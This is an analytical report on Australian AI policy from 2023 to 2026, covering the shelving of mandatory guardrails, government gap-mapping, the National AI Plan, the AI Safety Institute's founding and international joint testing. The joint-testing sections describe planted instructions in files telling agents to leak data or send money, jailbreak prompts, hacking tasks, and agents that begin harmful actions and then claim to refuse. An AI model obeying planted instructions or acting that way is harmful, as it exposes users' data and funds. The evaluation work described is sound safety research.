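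The commission wanted officials to build on existing gap analyses of current rules, which it said "need to be expanded and completed" (quoted in Barnold Law, 2025). It also stressed that a stable regulatory environment encourages investment in AI.

The CV-screening tool shows how the procedure would work. If the tool marks women down, sex discrimination law already forbids an employer to reject them for that reason. There is still a gap, because an applicant who does not know that software rejected her cannot easily use that law. Parliament could close it by requiring employers to disclose any automated ranking, whether the program uses machine learning or a simple points table. Such a rule is technology-neutral, so it would not go out of date when the software changed.

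The procedure is harder to apply to the company that built the tool. Someone would have to find or extend an existing law to make a software developer test for bias before selling to an employer. Product safety law might serve as a model, but it usually deals with injury, and a rejected job application is a different kind of harm. If no existing law could be extended that far, the commission's test would allow an AI-specific rule.

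General-purpose models are an even harder case, because the question is whether any existing law could make their developers look for dangerous abilities before release. For these models, the analysis may reach the commission's last resort quite early.

### The economic value of AI

The commission's argument drew much of its force from AI's potential economic value. If that value is large, a rule that slows adoption could cost the economy a great deal. The value is uncertain, as the commission had acknowledged in its 2024 submission to the Senate inquiry. In the passage quoted in Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, the commission expected AI to make a sizeable contribution but thought it difficult to produce a robust estimate of future gains, because patterns of use were still forming and the technology was changing fast.

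The commission cited an estimate that generative AI could add up to $115 billion to the Australian economy by 2030, or 5 per cent of gross domestic product. This looks like a yearly gain, since $115 billion is 5 per cent of $2.3 trillion, which is close to Australia's annual output. McGrath and Reynolds cited the same amount as an annual figure.

Using this number as evidence against the guardrails requires knowing what share of the gain they would prevent, which the Senate chapter does not give. The loss would be a little over $1 billion a year if they prevented 1 per cent of the gain, and $11.5 billion if they prevented 10 per cent. The estimate is also an upper limit, and it does not compare an economy with guardrails to one without them. The industry department had not put a dollar figure on its three options either, so the debate went ahead without a public estimate of the cost of regulating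 or of waiting.

It is even debatable whether rules slow AI adoption or speed it up. The government wrote in its plan that Australia could not seize the opportunities of AI if people did not trust it. A hospital might buy a diagnostic tool sooner if it knew that someone had been required to test it. Rules can therefore increase adoption in some fields and slow it in others, which a single figure for the whole economy does not show.

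### The replies from supporters of an AI Act

Australians for AI Safety, a campaign group, published its own gap study in August 2025, while the government was holding an Economic Reform Roundtable on productivity. The group surveyed dozens of experts and, according to InnovationAus, concluded that existing rules were "inadequate" for the emerging risks of general-purpose models and that only an Australian AI Act could close the gaps. In its press release, the group accepted that the existing approach favoured by Ayres was relevant to some risks.

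The study came from a group that already wanted an AI Act, and its survey records what experts believe about the law, which cannot replace reading the statutes. The study's concession makes it more useful because it narrows the dispute. The campaigners and the commission could agree that consumer law covers a chatbot that gives customers false information about refunds, and still disagree about a model that might help someone write malicious software.

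In December, academics at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, called the view the commission favoured "not well supported" in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*. In their opinion, the limits they had pointed to in the existing frameworks in 2023 remained, as did the difficulties the government had identified.

On balance, the commission had the stronger argument about familiar uses of AI. Where a regulator already supervises a field, such as lending or medical devices, it makes sense to find out what the current law covers before adding another. A new Act would also take time to draft, and people would rely on existing law in the meantime.

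The commission's case for the pause itself was weaker. The pause would end when the gap analysis did, so a government in no hurry to regulate could prolong the pause by neglecting the analysis. Waiting does little harm when a mistake is easy to reverse, such as a wrongly flagged invoice, but the government had said in January 2024 that some harm from AI might be permanent. Anyone who wanted to amend existing laws first also had to answer the department's 2024 warning about gaps and inconsistencies.

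### Treasury's review of consumer law

The Australian Treasury (2025) reviewed how the Australian Consumer Law applies to AI, including its rules on safety, misleading conduct, unfair contract terms and consumer guarantees. *AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that the review found the law's broad principles generally well adapted to AI. The law offers remedies ranging from refunds to product recalls, and manufacturers can be liable for unsafe goods without proof of fault.

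On 3 October 2025 the Australian Treasury published its conclusion that a few minor changes would make the rules clearer and that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission already had the tools it needed to manage the risks of AI products.

The review was good evidence for the Productivity Commission's method, because officials had taken one law, looked for gaps and found small ones. It was much weaker evidence about AI law in general. A job applicant rejected by a CV-screening tool has bought nothing from the software company or the employer, so consumer guarantees do not help her. The review could show that shoppers had adequate protection, but it left job applicants, patients and tenants to other laws and reviews.

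### Six practices in place of ten voluntary guardrails

Later in October 2025 the National AI Centre released its Guidance for AI Adoption, which replaced the ten guardrails of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard with six practices. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources described them as a way to build safety, transparency and ethical conduct into the development and use of AI. The new guidance was also voluntary.

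The centre wanted guidance that small organisations could use. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026), the government's reply to the Senate committee, the guidance came with resources such as editable AI policy templates. A small travel agency owner who wants staff to use a chatbot to answer customers can adapt a template in an afternoon. Under the old standard, she would have started with ten guardrails closely resembling those meant to be mandatory for hospitals and banks.

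Most of the voluntary guardrails had a mandatory counterpart, so a company that followed the old standard was also preparing for the expected law. The simpler format, with six practices, lost that item-by-item match. The change may mean that officials had given up on the mandatory version by October, but the wish to help small firms explains it just as well. The government could have issued simple guidance for a travel agency alongside strict duties for the maker of a medical system.

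### The search for gaps in the law

The same month, officials began a hurried survey of existing law. On the afternoon of Friday 24 October 2025, the acting head of the industry department's AI Governance Branch asked departments across government for information by noon the following Friday, according to emails that the Department of Home Affairs released under the Freedom of Information Act. The emails carried a Cabinet marking, and the Department of Finance helped run the survey.

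Each portfolio (a department together with the agencies under the same ministers) received a spreadsheet and a draft classification of harms. Officials were to list the AI harms within their responsibilities, then the laws, codes or other instruments that dealt with each one, and any reviews or reforms in progress. For deepfakes used in online harassment, for example, an official would enter the type of harm and list the online safety laws beside it.

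The written answers to officials' questions limited the report to a narrow scope. It would show the government how existing laws addressed AI risks, but it was "not a gap analysis". Agencies that saw gaps could discuss them with the two departments running the exercise. The report would focus on harms that had already occurred, and agencies did not have to consider future ones. They could include harm seen overseas if they thought it relevant to Australia.

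The Department of Home Affairs sent its answer at 11.56 am on the day of the deadline, after consulting seven agencies, including the federal police and the domestic intelligence service. It warned that the answer was not exhaustive, authoritative or a gap analysis, and that no legal team had reviewed it. It added that almost any harm could involve its portfolio if severe enough. On 3 November an industry department manager wrote that staff were compiling the report that day and the next.

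Such a map could help ministers see which agencies had relevant powers if voice-cloning fraud suddenly increased. But a list of laws that relate to a harm does not show whether they prevent it, or whether a victim could win a case under them. Officials also concentrated on harm that had already happened, which left out most of what worried supporters of rules for frontier AI. The exercise fell well short of what the Productivity Commission had asked for in August.

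The government had done other work on the subject. Besides Treasury's review, the health department had examined AI in healthcare, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration had reviewed the rules for medical software. Each of these reviews covered its own field in more depth.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also lists an "attachment to Cabinet submission in relation to artificial intelligence gap analysis" in its log of released documents (entry 26/057, request number 300506). The one-line entry does not date the attachment or describe its findings. The attachment may be the October map under another name, or it may belong to a separate study from before or after the National AI Plan. The entry is evidence that officials prepared material on the subject for Cabinet, but not that they found the existing laws sufficient.

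### The drafts of the National AI Plan

Staff in Ayres's office were editing drafts of the plan within days of the mapping exercise. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has released emails from 6 to 27 November 2025. One from 9 November has the subject line "Draft AI Plan and Regulatory Mapping documents", so the minister's office had some form of regulatory mapping alongside the draft.

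File names from 6 and 9 November label the text an "exposure draft", which normally means a version that a government publishes for comment. The label was gone by 16 November. The government may have considered consulting on the plan and then decided against it, but the file names are weak evidence for that.

The uncensored passages are about workers. On 6 November the minister's office asked for a longer section on how AI affects workers, and wanted it to say that technology in general, not only AI, causes harms such as surveillance and more intense work. A mid-November draft promised workers consultation on AI in the workplace, and the version sent on 27 November promised "meaningful consultation". The minister's office was then still waiting for final edits from the offices of the prime minister and the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth.

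None of the released text mentions the guardrails, so the drafts cannot show whether the plan ever included them or who took them out. The drafts show that the prime minister's office had a say in the wording until the last week, which makes it less likely that the final position was Ayres's alone.

### What the plan said about regulation

In the plan's chapter on safety, the government said that existing, largely technology-neutral laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Regulators would continue to handle harm in their own fields, and the government would update laws or introduce targeted new ones where needed. It listed work in progress on privacy, copyright, healthcare, online safety and consumer law. Regulators would report any gaps they found to the new AI Safety Institute.

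At the end of the chapter, the government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation to deal with bad actors or broader harms. It did not say when it would decide this or how serious a gap in regulation would have to be.

The chapter does not mention the mandatory guardrails, an AI Act or the ten voluntary guardrails, only the six practices that had replaced the voluntary ones. Many readers drew their own conclusions from the omission. *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* reported that the government had rejected a stand-alone Act, and Startup Daily said the plan had made this clear. The law firm Maddocks was more cautious, calling AI-specific legislation unlikely "for now".

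The cautious reading fits the text better. The government left the guardrails out of the plan and described a different policy. It did not reject them or formally postpone them, since a postponement would have needed a date or at least a condition for returning to them. For a software company deciding whether to spend money preparing for the guardrails, the effect was the same as an indefinite delay.

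The plan followed the Productivity Commission's advice in substance but not on timing. It started from existing law, preferred targeted changes and set aside the mandatory guardrails. However, the commission had wanted the gap analysis completed before the government decided about AI-specific rules, while the plan made the search for gaps open-ended.

### Evidence about the motives

Ministers gave some of their reasons in public. They wanted the economic benefits of AI and believed existing laws covered much of the danger, and Charlton argued that detailed rules would soon be out of date. They also wanted investment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) reported $10 billion of investment in Australian data centres during 2024, and said companies had announced investments since 2023 that could grow to more than $100 billion. In the plan, the government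 promised "clear and stable conditions" to attract more.

It is plausible that the government dropped the guardrails to please investors, or because the commission had persuaded it, but the order of events doesn't prove either. Business groups had asked for restraint, the commission recommended a pause in August, and a pause was in place by December. The same sequence would have appeared if ministers had already made up their minds and welcomed the commission's report as support. The Cabinet submissions could settle the matter, but the released emails contain only fragments of the work around them.

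### Reactions to the plan

Academics disagreed over whether the plan was careful or merely slow. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* quoted Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, who welcomed a nuanced approach "premised on a regulatory gap-analysis". That description fits the commission's method and Treasury's review, but it fits the October exercise less well, because the organisers had told everyone involved that they were doing something other than a gap analysis.

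Another expert in the same article compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules, because AI agents carry out tasks as well as producing text. The comparison is only partly right, since a company can still be liable if its agent misleads a customer, as it would be for a careless employee. It works better for harm with no obvious defendant, such as when several companies' agents interact and produce a result that none of the owners intended.

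In *Australia's national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI*, Russ-Smith, Motsi-Omoijiade and Lazarus called reliance on existing law "false hope" and saw the plan as a retreat from safeguards the government had promised, although it had promised only to consider and consult on them. The trade publication MLex asked in *Is Australia's light-touch approach to regulating AI innovative or insufficient* whether the government had merely put off difficult choices.

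The government took 16 months to respond to the Senate committee's call for an AI Act. Its response, tabled on 1 April 2026, grouped that recommendation with six others from the final report. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources called a comprehensive regulatory approach "essential" and then repeated the plan's commitment to existing law almost word for word. That position lasted until July, when the government announced binding rules for data centres. In August 2026 parliament appointed a new joint committee on AI. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that the committee's tasks include reviewing whether existing laws are adequate.

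## Australia's part in international AI safety work, 2023 to 2026

Australian researchers were testing AI models with other governments while ministers were setting aside the mandatory guardrails. Australia became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, a year before it announced an institute of its own. Until that announcement, the industry department represented the country, with researchers from several smaller organisations and from CSIRO, the national science agency.

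### What Australia signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Australia, 27 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that they would cooperate on research into the risks. The declaration included no request for any country to create a new body.

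In May 2024 Australia, nine other countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and an attached statement of intent on AI safety science. The signatories supported one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions. A research programme at an existing agency would have fitted this wording, though commentators have often treated the signing as Australia's promise to found an institute. Australia's AI Safety Institute describes the declaration only as confirming a commitment among countries to advance the science of AI safety.

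At the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, Australia signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The Paris statement contained no promise of an institute either. All three summit texts were political declarations and were not legally binding. The Seoul summit still created an expectation that Australia would set up an institute, because several other signatories already had one or were setting one up.

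### A founding member without an institute

The Network also began at Seoul. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the launch to Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

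Australia could join the Network without having an institute of its own. The Network's mission statement described its members as AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), and the industry department could act as such an office.

Australia came to the first meeting with CSIRO funding for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated images used for fraud or sexual abuse. The agency was investing A$2.2 million a year, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. Governments and charities together announced more than US$11 million for this research. It is unclear from NIST's wording whether the Australian money was new.

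For the joint tests, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources drew on a wider group. Its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists researchers from CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales. The same five organisations appear in the department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), about an earlier exercise on languages. Australia therefore had researchers who could test AI models before it had an AI safety institute.

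### Why two teams can score the same model differently

The US, British and Singaporean institutes ran the Network's first joint exercise, a trial, in October and November 2024. The three teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the US company Meta, on the same public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Australia did not run any of the tests.

Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9 per cent on school mathematics problems, while the American team scored it at 96.4. As the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains, the teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

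The teams got different scores for the same model on a reading test. The American team, which wrote more detailed instructions for the model, scored it at 82.7 out of 100, against 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. There was no mistake to fix, because the teams had tested the model under different conditions. Anyone comparing the scores would need to know how hard each team had tried to get good answers.

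### The exercise on languages

Australia took part in the second exercise, which compared models' safeguards across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Singapore led the exercise and ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia ran the Mandarin tests independently in a slightly different computing environment, to find out whether the difference affected the results.

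Human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but their results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of their English results. They were weakest at resisting jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

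The members also wanted to know whether a third AI model could do the reviewing, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. This AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin answers and 18.9 per cent of the Japanese ones. It often gave too much weight to warnings. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair, and the model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The AI judge accepted the answer because of that warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because it helped with the test.

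Some test prompts were not valid in every country. Canada's reviewers found that a question meant to test respect for copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was harmless under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Australia would also have to check tests from other countries against its own law.

### The exercise on AI agents

Australia did more in the third exercise, the largest the Network had run. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) dates the results to July 2025, when the members met in Vancouver. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because the tester has to judge a series of actions. In the Korean tests, for example, some agents started a harmful action and then refused the request in their final message.

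*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led those on hacking.

For fraud and leaks, the members tested two unnamed models, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B), on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could not send real money or data to anyone. There were three kinds of task:

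- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a planted instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the job.
- A user asks for something harmless that carries a risk, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent should leave the password out or ask first.

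Singapore ran the main tests, and each member then reviewed the results in one or more languages. Australia reviewed the Mandarin results, Canada the Farsi and Telugu, France the French, Korea the Korean and Singapore the Hindi. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Australia, Japan and Korea also checked Singapore's review of the English results, and Australia and France proposed additional measures.

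Model A passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and Model B about 23 per cent. Both did much worse than the chatbots had in the language exercise, which used different models and tasks. Some failures involved no harmful action, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless job or, in the third kind of task, could not operate its tools. In English, agents failed about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out.

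Australia's review of the Mandarin results shows how much the pass rates varied:

| Task | Model A, English | Model A, Mandarin | Model B, English | Model B, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud | 56% | 38% | 44% | 28% |
| Harmful request, leak | 34% | 17% | 10% | 21% |
| Planted instruction, fraud | 31% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Planted instruction, leak | 84% | 56% | 4% | 20% |
| Harmless but risky request, leak | 72% | 68% | 12% | 48% |

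Model A did worse in Mandarin on every kind of task. Model B did better in Mandarin whenever the danger was a leak, which seems odd because its developer does not list Chinese as a supported language. The Australian reviewers attributed Model B's poor English score on the harmless requests mainly to technical failures, such as stopping halfway through a task.

Canada's reviewers noticed a related problem in Farsi. Agents often began a harmful task in both English and Farsi, but they were less likely to finish it in Farsi because they could not work the translated tools. A tester who looks only at the pass rate could easily mistake this inability for safe behaviour. The reviewers expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

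The samples were also small. Only 13 fraud tasks contained planted instructions, and Model A passed one of them (8 per cent) in Mandarin and all 13 in Kiswahili. Part of that gap might reflect a real difference between languages, but part might also come from the translations, the reviewers' judgement or luck, since the members ran each model only once in each language.

Even for English, the chapters give slightly different overall pass rates for Model A, with 57.1 per cent in the Canadian chapter, 59.5 in the Korean and 60 in the French. The teams may have dealt differently with runs that nobody could classify as a pass or a failure.

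The same problem probably affects the results for AI judges. Seah and colleagues report that, across all languages, the better of two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases. But the Australian chapter gives Mandarin rates of 34 per cent for fraud and 52 per cent for leaks, which combined are above that range. The overall figures exclude runs that the human reviewers could not classify, while the Australian reviewers cite such runs as one cause of their high numbers.

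### The hacking tests

The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open models, here called Model E and Model F. In each puzzle, an agent has to break into a file or system and find a hidden string of text. The puzzles came from two sets, Intercode, which has 79, and Cybench, which has 40 at a professional level. The teams normally gave each agent ten attempts at every puzzle.

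With the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench. Model F succeeded in 56.5 per cent and 8.2 per cent. An official might have thought both models were capable hackers after seeing only the Intercode scores, or dismissed them after seeing only the Cybench scores.

The teams then changed one setting at a time to see what else mattered. Most changes made little difference:

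- Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes.
- Telling the agents to reason step by step did not help.
- When the teams took away a tool, the agents usually found another way, for example by running system commands from inside a Python program.
- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their analysis but as Model F in their summary.

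Faults in the tests were a bigger concern. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called encrypt.txt when the file was called encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40 per cent of Model F's failures and 13 per cent of Model E's. A better agent might have got around these faults, but the scores may still understate what the models could do. For a government trying to spot dangerous abilities, underestimating them is more worrying than overestimating them.

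Repeating the tests also mattered, because Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same with 39. The fraud and leak tests had one run each, so they could not reveal such variation. Given these problems, Seah and colleagues were right to present the exercise as a study of testing methods rather than a ranking of models.

### San Diego and the new name

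Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met again in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. They renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the Network's evolving priorities and stressed that public trust would help people adopt AI.

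Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, placed the decision in a wider trend. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government said it took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and did not mention safety as an aim.

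The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the Network. It changed the work less than the headlines suggested, because the joint exercises had always been about measurement. Australia had announced its institute less than two weeks earlier and kept "safety" in its name.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement and five open questions that the Network published in February 2026. Several of the points match lessons from the joint exercises: testers should publish their methods, report how uncertain their results are, look through records of what the model did and consider different languages. The members had not agreed on how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it, or on how much to publish when a detailed method could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

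The members planned to meet again at the AI summit in India that month, and Britain committed to leading work on more detailed guidance later in the year. The members also met in Seoul during the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). Australia remained a member throughout, but the February statement is joint and does not attribute points to individual countries. NIST claimed that much of it reflected the US centre's own work. The Mandarin reviews and hacking tests of 2025 show Australia's contribution much more clearly.

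### The memorandum with the UK institute

On 25 May 2026 Andrew Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra. According to the Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, the two institutes would share information about new AI abilities, risks and testing methods, carry out joint research, and support the Network.

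The British announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, put more emphasis on cyber attacks than the Australian one. It also said the agreement would "open the door to staff exchanges", which the Australian announcement did not mention. Exchanges may be the most useful part for Australia, since a tester who spends six months in London can learn things that rarely get into a published report, such as which tests failed and why.

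Neither government announced a budget, a number of exchanges or a date for the first joint project. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes the three kinds of cooperation as aims and the Australian institute as "currently being established". Australia was therefore promising the institute's cooperation before the institute was fully set up.

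Australia's agreement with Canada shows how little such a document may require. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), published in March, creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Each side pays its own costs and can leave with six months' notice, and the two governments would settle any dispute by talking. The memorandum does not authorise either side to share classified information. It does set some deadlines, including one of 180 days for agreeing on a joint workplan. The British memorandum may differ on any of these points.

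The UK and Australia had already agreed a memorandum on online safety in 2024, which covered child safety, illegal content and the harms of generative AI, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

### What membership gives a small institute

The most obvious benefit is shared labour. In the exercise on agents, the members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools. Australia reviewed one language besides English and could learn from the results in all nine languages. The exercises also used testing software built in Singapore and Britain, and a small institute that adopts it can spend its time on tests instead of programming. Joint testing also helps members find mistakes. In the trial with Llama, Singapore found its error because two other teams had tested the same model and were willing to share their code.

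The published results are less useful to Australian regulators. Seah and colleagues did not name the models they tested, and Vij and colleagues named theirs but did not say which score belonged to which model. A regulator worried about a bank's new AI agent could learn from the exercises how agents tend to fail, but not whether that particular agent leaks account details. To find out, the institute would need its own testers and access to the product. Access to an unreleased model usually requires an agreement with the developer.

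The members also choose subjects that matter to many countries. Neither exercise that Australia joined included an Aboriginal language or tasks written for Australian public services. If the government wants to know whether an agent can safely handle a Medicare claim, Australians will probably have to write that test.

Cooperation also depends on the interests of the other members. NIST stated that the US centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. That is normal in international work, but it gives Australia a reason to keep enough expertise of its own to question a partner's results. In the hacking tests, for example, someone had to read the records of individual attempts to discover that a wrong file name had caused some of the failures.

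## The decision to found the institute, its money and its place in the industry department

By November 2025 Australia had belonged to the Network for a year without having an institute. Campaigners, researchers, a business lobby and an independent MP had all asked the government to create one, though not all of them wanted the same kind of institute. The government agreed that month, put the new body inside the industry department and gave it an average of about $7.5 million a year.

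### Who asked for an institute

Australia's AI safety community had been asking for an institute since 2023. In March 2025 hundreds of AI experts, public figures and other citizens called on the government to found one and to adopt guardrails for high-risk AI, according to EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a press release from the campaign group Australians for AI Safety. The group listed other supporters of an institute, including the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Policy Design Institute, Electronic Frontiers Australia and the youth advocacy group Prevention United.

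A business lobby and a digital rights group could probably agree on an institute because it would place no duties on any company. The government set aside the guardrails, which would have imposed such duties, a week after it announced the institute. The signatories of the March letter therefore got one of the two things they asked for.

Supporters disagreed about which dangers the institute should study. Alexander Saeri, a researcher at the University of Queensland, wanted it to focus on frontier AI and on risks likely to cause severe or catastrophic harm. His colleague Michael Noetel wanted a leader with "credibility in Silicon Valley" who could attract staff and negotiate with AI companies for access to their models. He argued that other parts of government were already working on current risks and on AI adoption.

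Kate Chaney, the independent MP for Curtin in Western Australia, wanted a broader institute. In *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute* (Chaney, 2025), she observed that institutes overseas tended to concentrate on unlikely catastrophes, while most present harm came from AI products already in wide use. Her proposed institute would test whether a new OpenAI model could help someone make a chemical weapon, track whether chatbots were playing a part in more suicides, and investigate incidents such as an automated government system miscalculating people's debts.

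Chaney did not want the institute to regulate companies or promote AI adoption, and she insisted that it be independent and well funded. The government followed her in giving it neither role and in having it address both present and future harms, but gave it much less independence and money than she wanted.

The campaigners cited a survey led by Noetel as evidence of public demand. In it, 90 per cent of respondents said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute working to understand its risks. People can answer such questions without weighing the cost or the alternatives, so the figure is better evidence of goodwill than of how much trust an institute would create.

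### The advisory body that the government dropped first

Before it chose an institute, the government planned to get expert advice from outside the public service. In 2024 Ed Husic, then industry minister, announced a permanent AI advisory body with members from civil society, industry and academia. It would have continued the kind of work done by his temporary expert group, whose term ended that June. The 2024 budget set aside $21.6 million for the advisory body and the National AI Centre, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

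The department received 275 applications. By February 2025 it had a shortlist of 12, and Husic had asked the nominees for their documents. The nominees then heard nothing for six months, according to Information Age's *Govt spent 200k on AI group before axing it*, which drew on papers the government had released under a Senate order. In August an official asked the office of Tim Ayres, the new minister, for permission to tell all applicants that the body would not go ahead. An adviser agreed to tell the 12 nominees but not the others, and said officials could deal with enquiries case by case.

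The selection had taken 15 months and cost $188,337, or nearly $15,700 per nominee, including advertising, background checks and advice on the fairness of the process. Officials prepared answers in case nominees complained. Staff were to say that the government had considered the appointments "in light of the rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and was thinking about how best to get expert advice in future.

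The department made the decision public in December, after the institute's announcement, in its answers to written questions from senators. Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, called the decision a blow to business. In *Labor silences business and panders to unions on AI*, he contrasted the loss of a forum for companies with Ayres's view that unions belonged at the "top table".

A government spokesperson replied that "a more dynamic and responsive approach" had replaced the advisory body. The government also said that the institute would itself monitor AI and look for gaps in regulation, instead of relying solely on outside experts. It added that ministers and the department were in continual contact with a wide range of such experts.

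The reply explains why the government wanted its own staff. An advisory panel that meets a few times a year cannot run thousands of tests on a new model. But the government could have had both staff and a panel, for instance by asking the 12 nominees to advise the institute. Outsiders on a panel can also criticise a minister's policy more freely than the minister's own staff.

### A campaigner's access to the minister's office

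Emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under the Freedom of Information Act give an example of contact with outside experts. Most are between the office of Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, and Good Ancestors, a Canberra non-profit that works on fairness between generations. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, is also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety.

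Good Ancestors and the Gradient Institute had drafted a proposal for an Australian institute in about late 2024. They argued that institutes overseas were neglecting AI agents and that an Australian one could fill the gap. On 20 November 2025, after a meeting at Parliament House, Good Ancestors sent the proposal to Charlton's office and noted that some of the overseas institutes had since begun to work on agents.

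At 8.27 am on 24 November, the day before the announcement, Charlton's office asked Good Ancestors for a time to talk. By 11.15 Good Ancestors had sent back a quote praising a "world-leading AI Safety Institute", and the office thanked it four minutes later. Most of the same wording appeared the next day under Sadler's name in the campaigners' press release. Sadler wrote his welcome after hearing from the minister's office, but it may well have been sincere, since he had wanted an institute for years.

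Sadler credited the decision to the experts and citizens who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. They probably helped by keeping ministers aware of the idea and giving officials a detailed proposal. The November meeting came too late to change much, because the department was drafting the media release that day and Ayres later spoke of several months of preparation. The government also had its own reasons to found an institute. Most of its partners in the Network had one, and it was about to publish a plan without mandatory guardrails, so it needed another safety measure.

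The emails record one organisation's dealings with one office, so they cannot show how often ministers heard from others. Good Ancestors also sent briefings to MPs of all parties. Still, informal contact favours people who live in Canberra and have time to meet advisers. A formal advisory body would at least have had a public list of members.

### The announcement and the establishment plan

Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025, during the National AI Centre's annual AI Week and on the same day as an industry AI conference at the National Press Club. They said it fulfilled a commitment Australia made at the Seoul summit. Ayres expected the institute to be running early in 2026 and said it would have "all the capabilities that it needs".

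Simon Writer, head of the Technology and Digital Policy Division, had approved a briefing for Ayres the day before. In the briefing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked the minister to note its approach by 8 December and called the institute a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI. The department withheld other passages to protect Cabinet secrecy, so the released papers do not show whether ministers considered alternatives such as a statutory agency.

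The department already had people who dealt with the Network, and the beginnings of a system for monitoring new risks and existing harms. It still needed specialist staff and computers for testing, and warned Ayres that getting them would take several months, with little progress over the summer holidays. It expected the more complex parts of the institute, including in-house testing of frontier AI, to be working by 30 April 2026.

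The Department of Industry, Science and Resources attached a two-page establishment plan with these stages:

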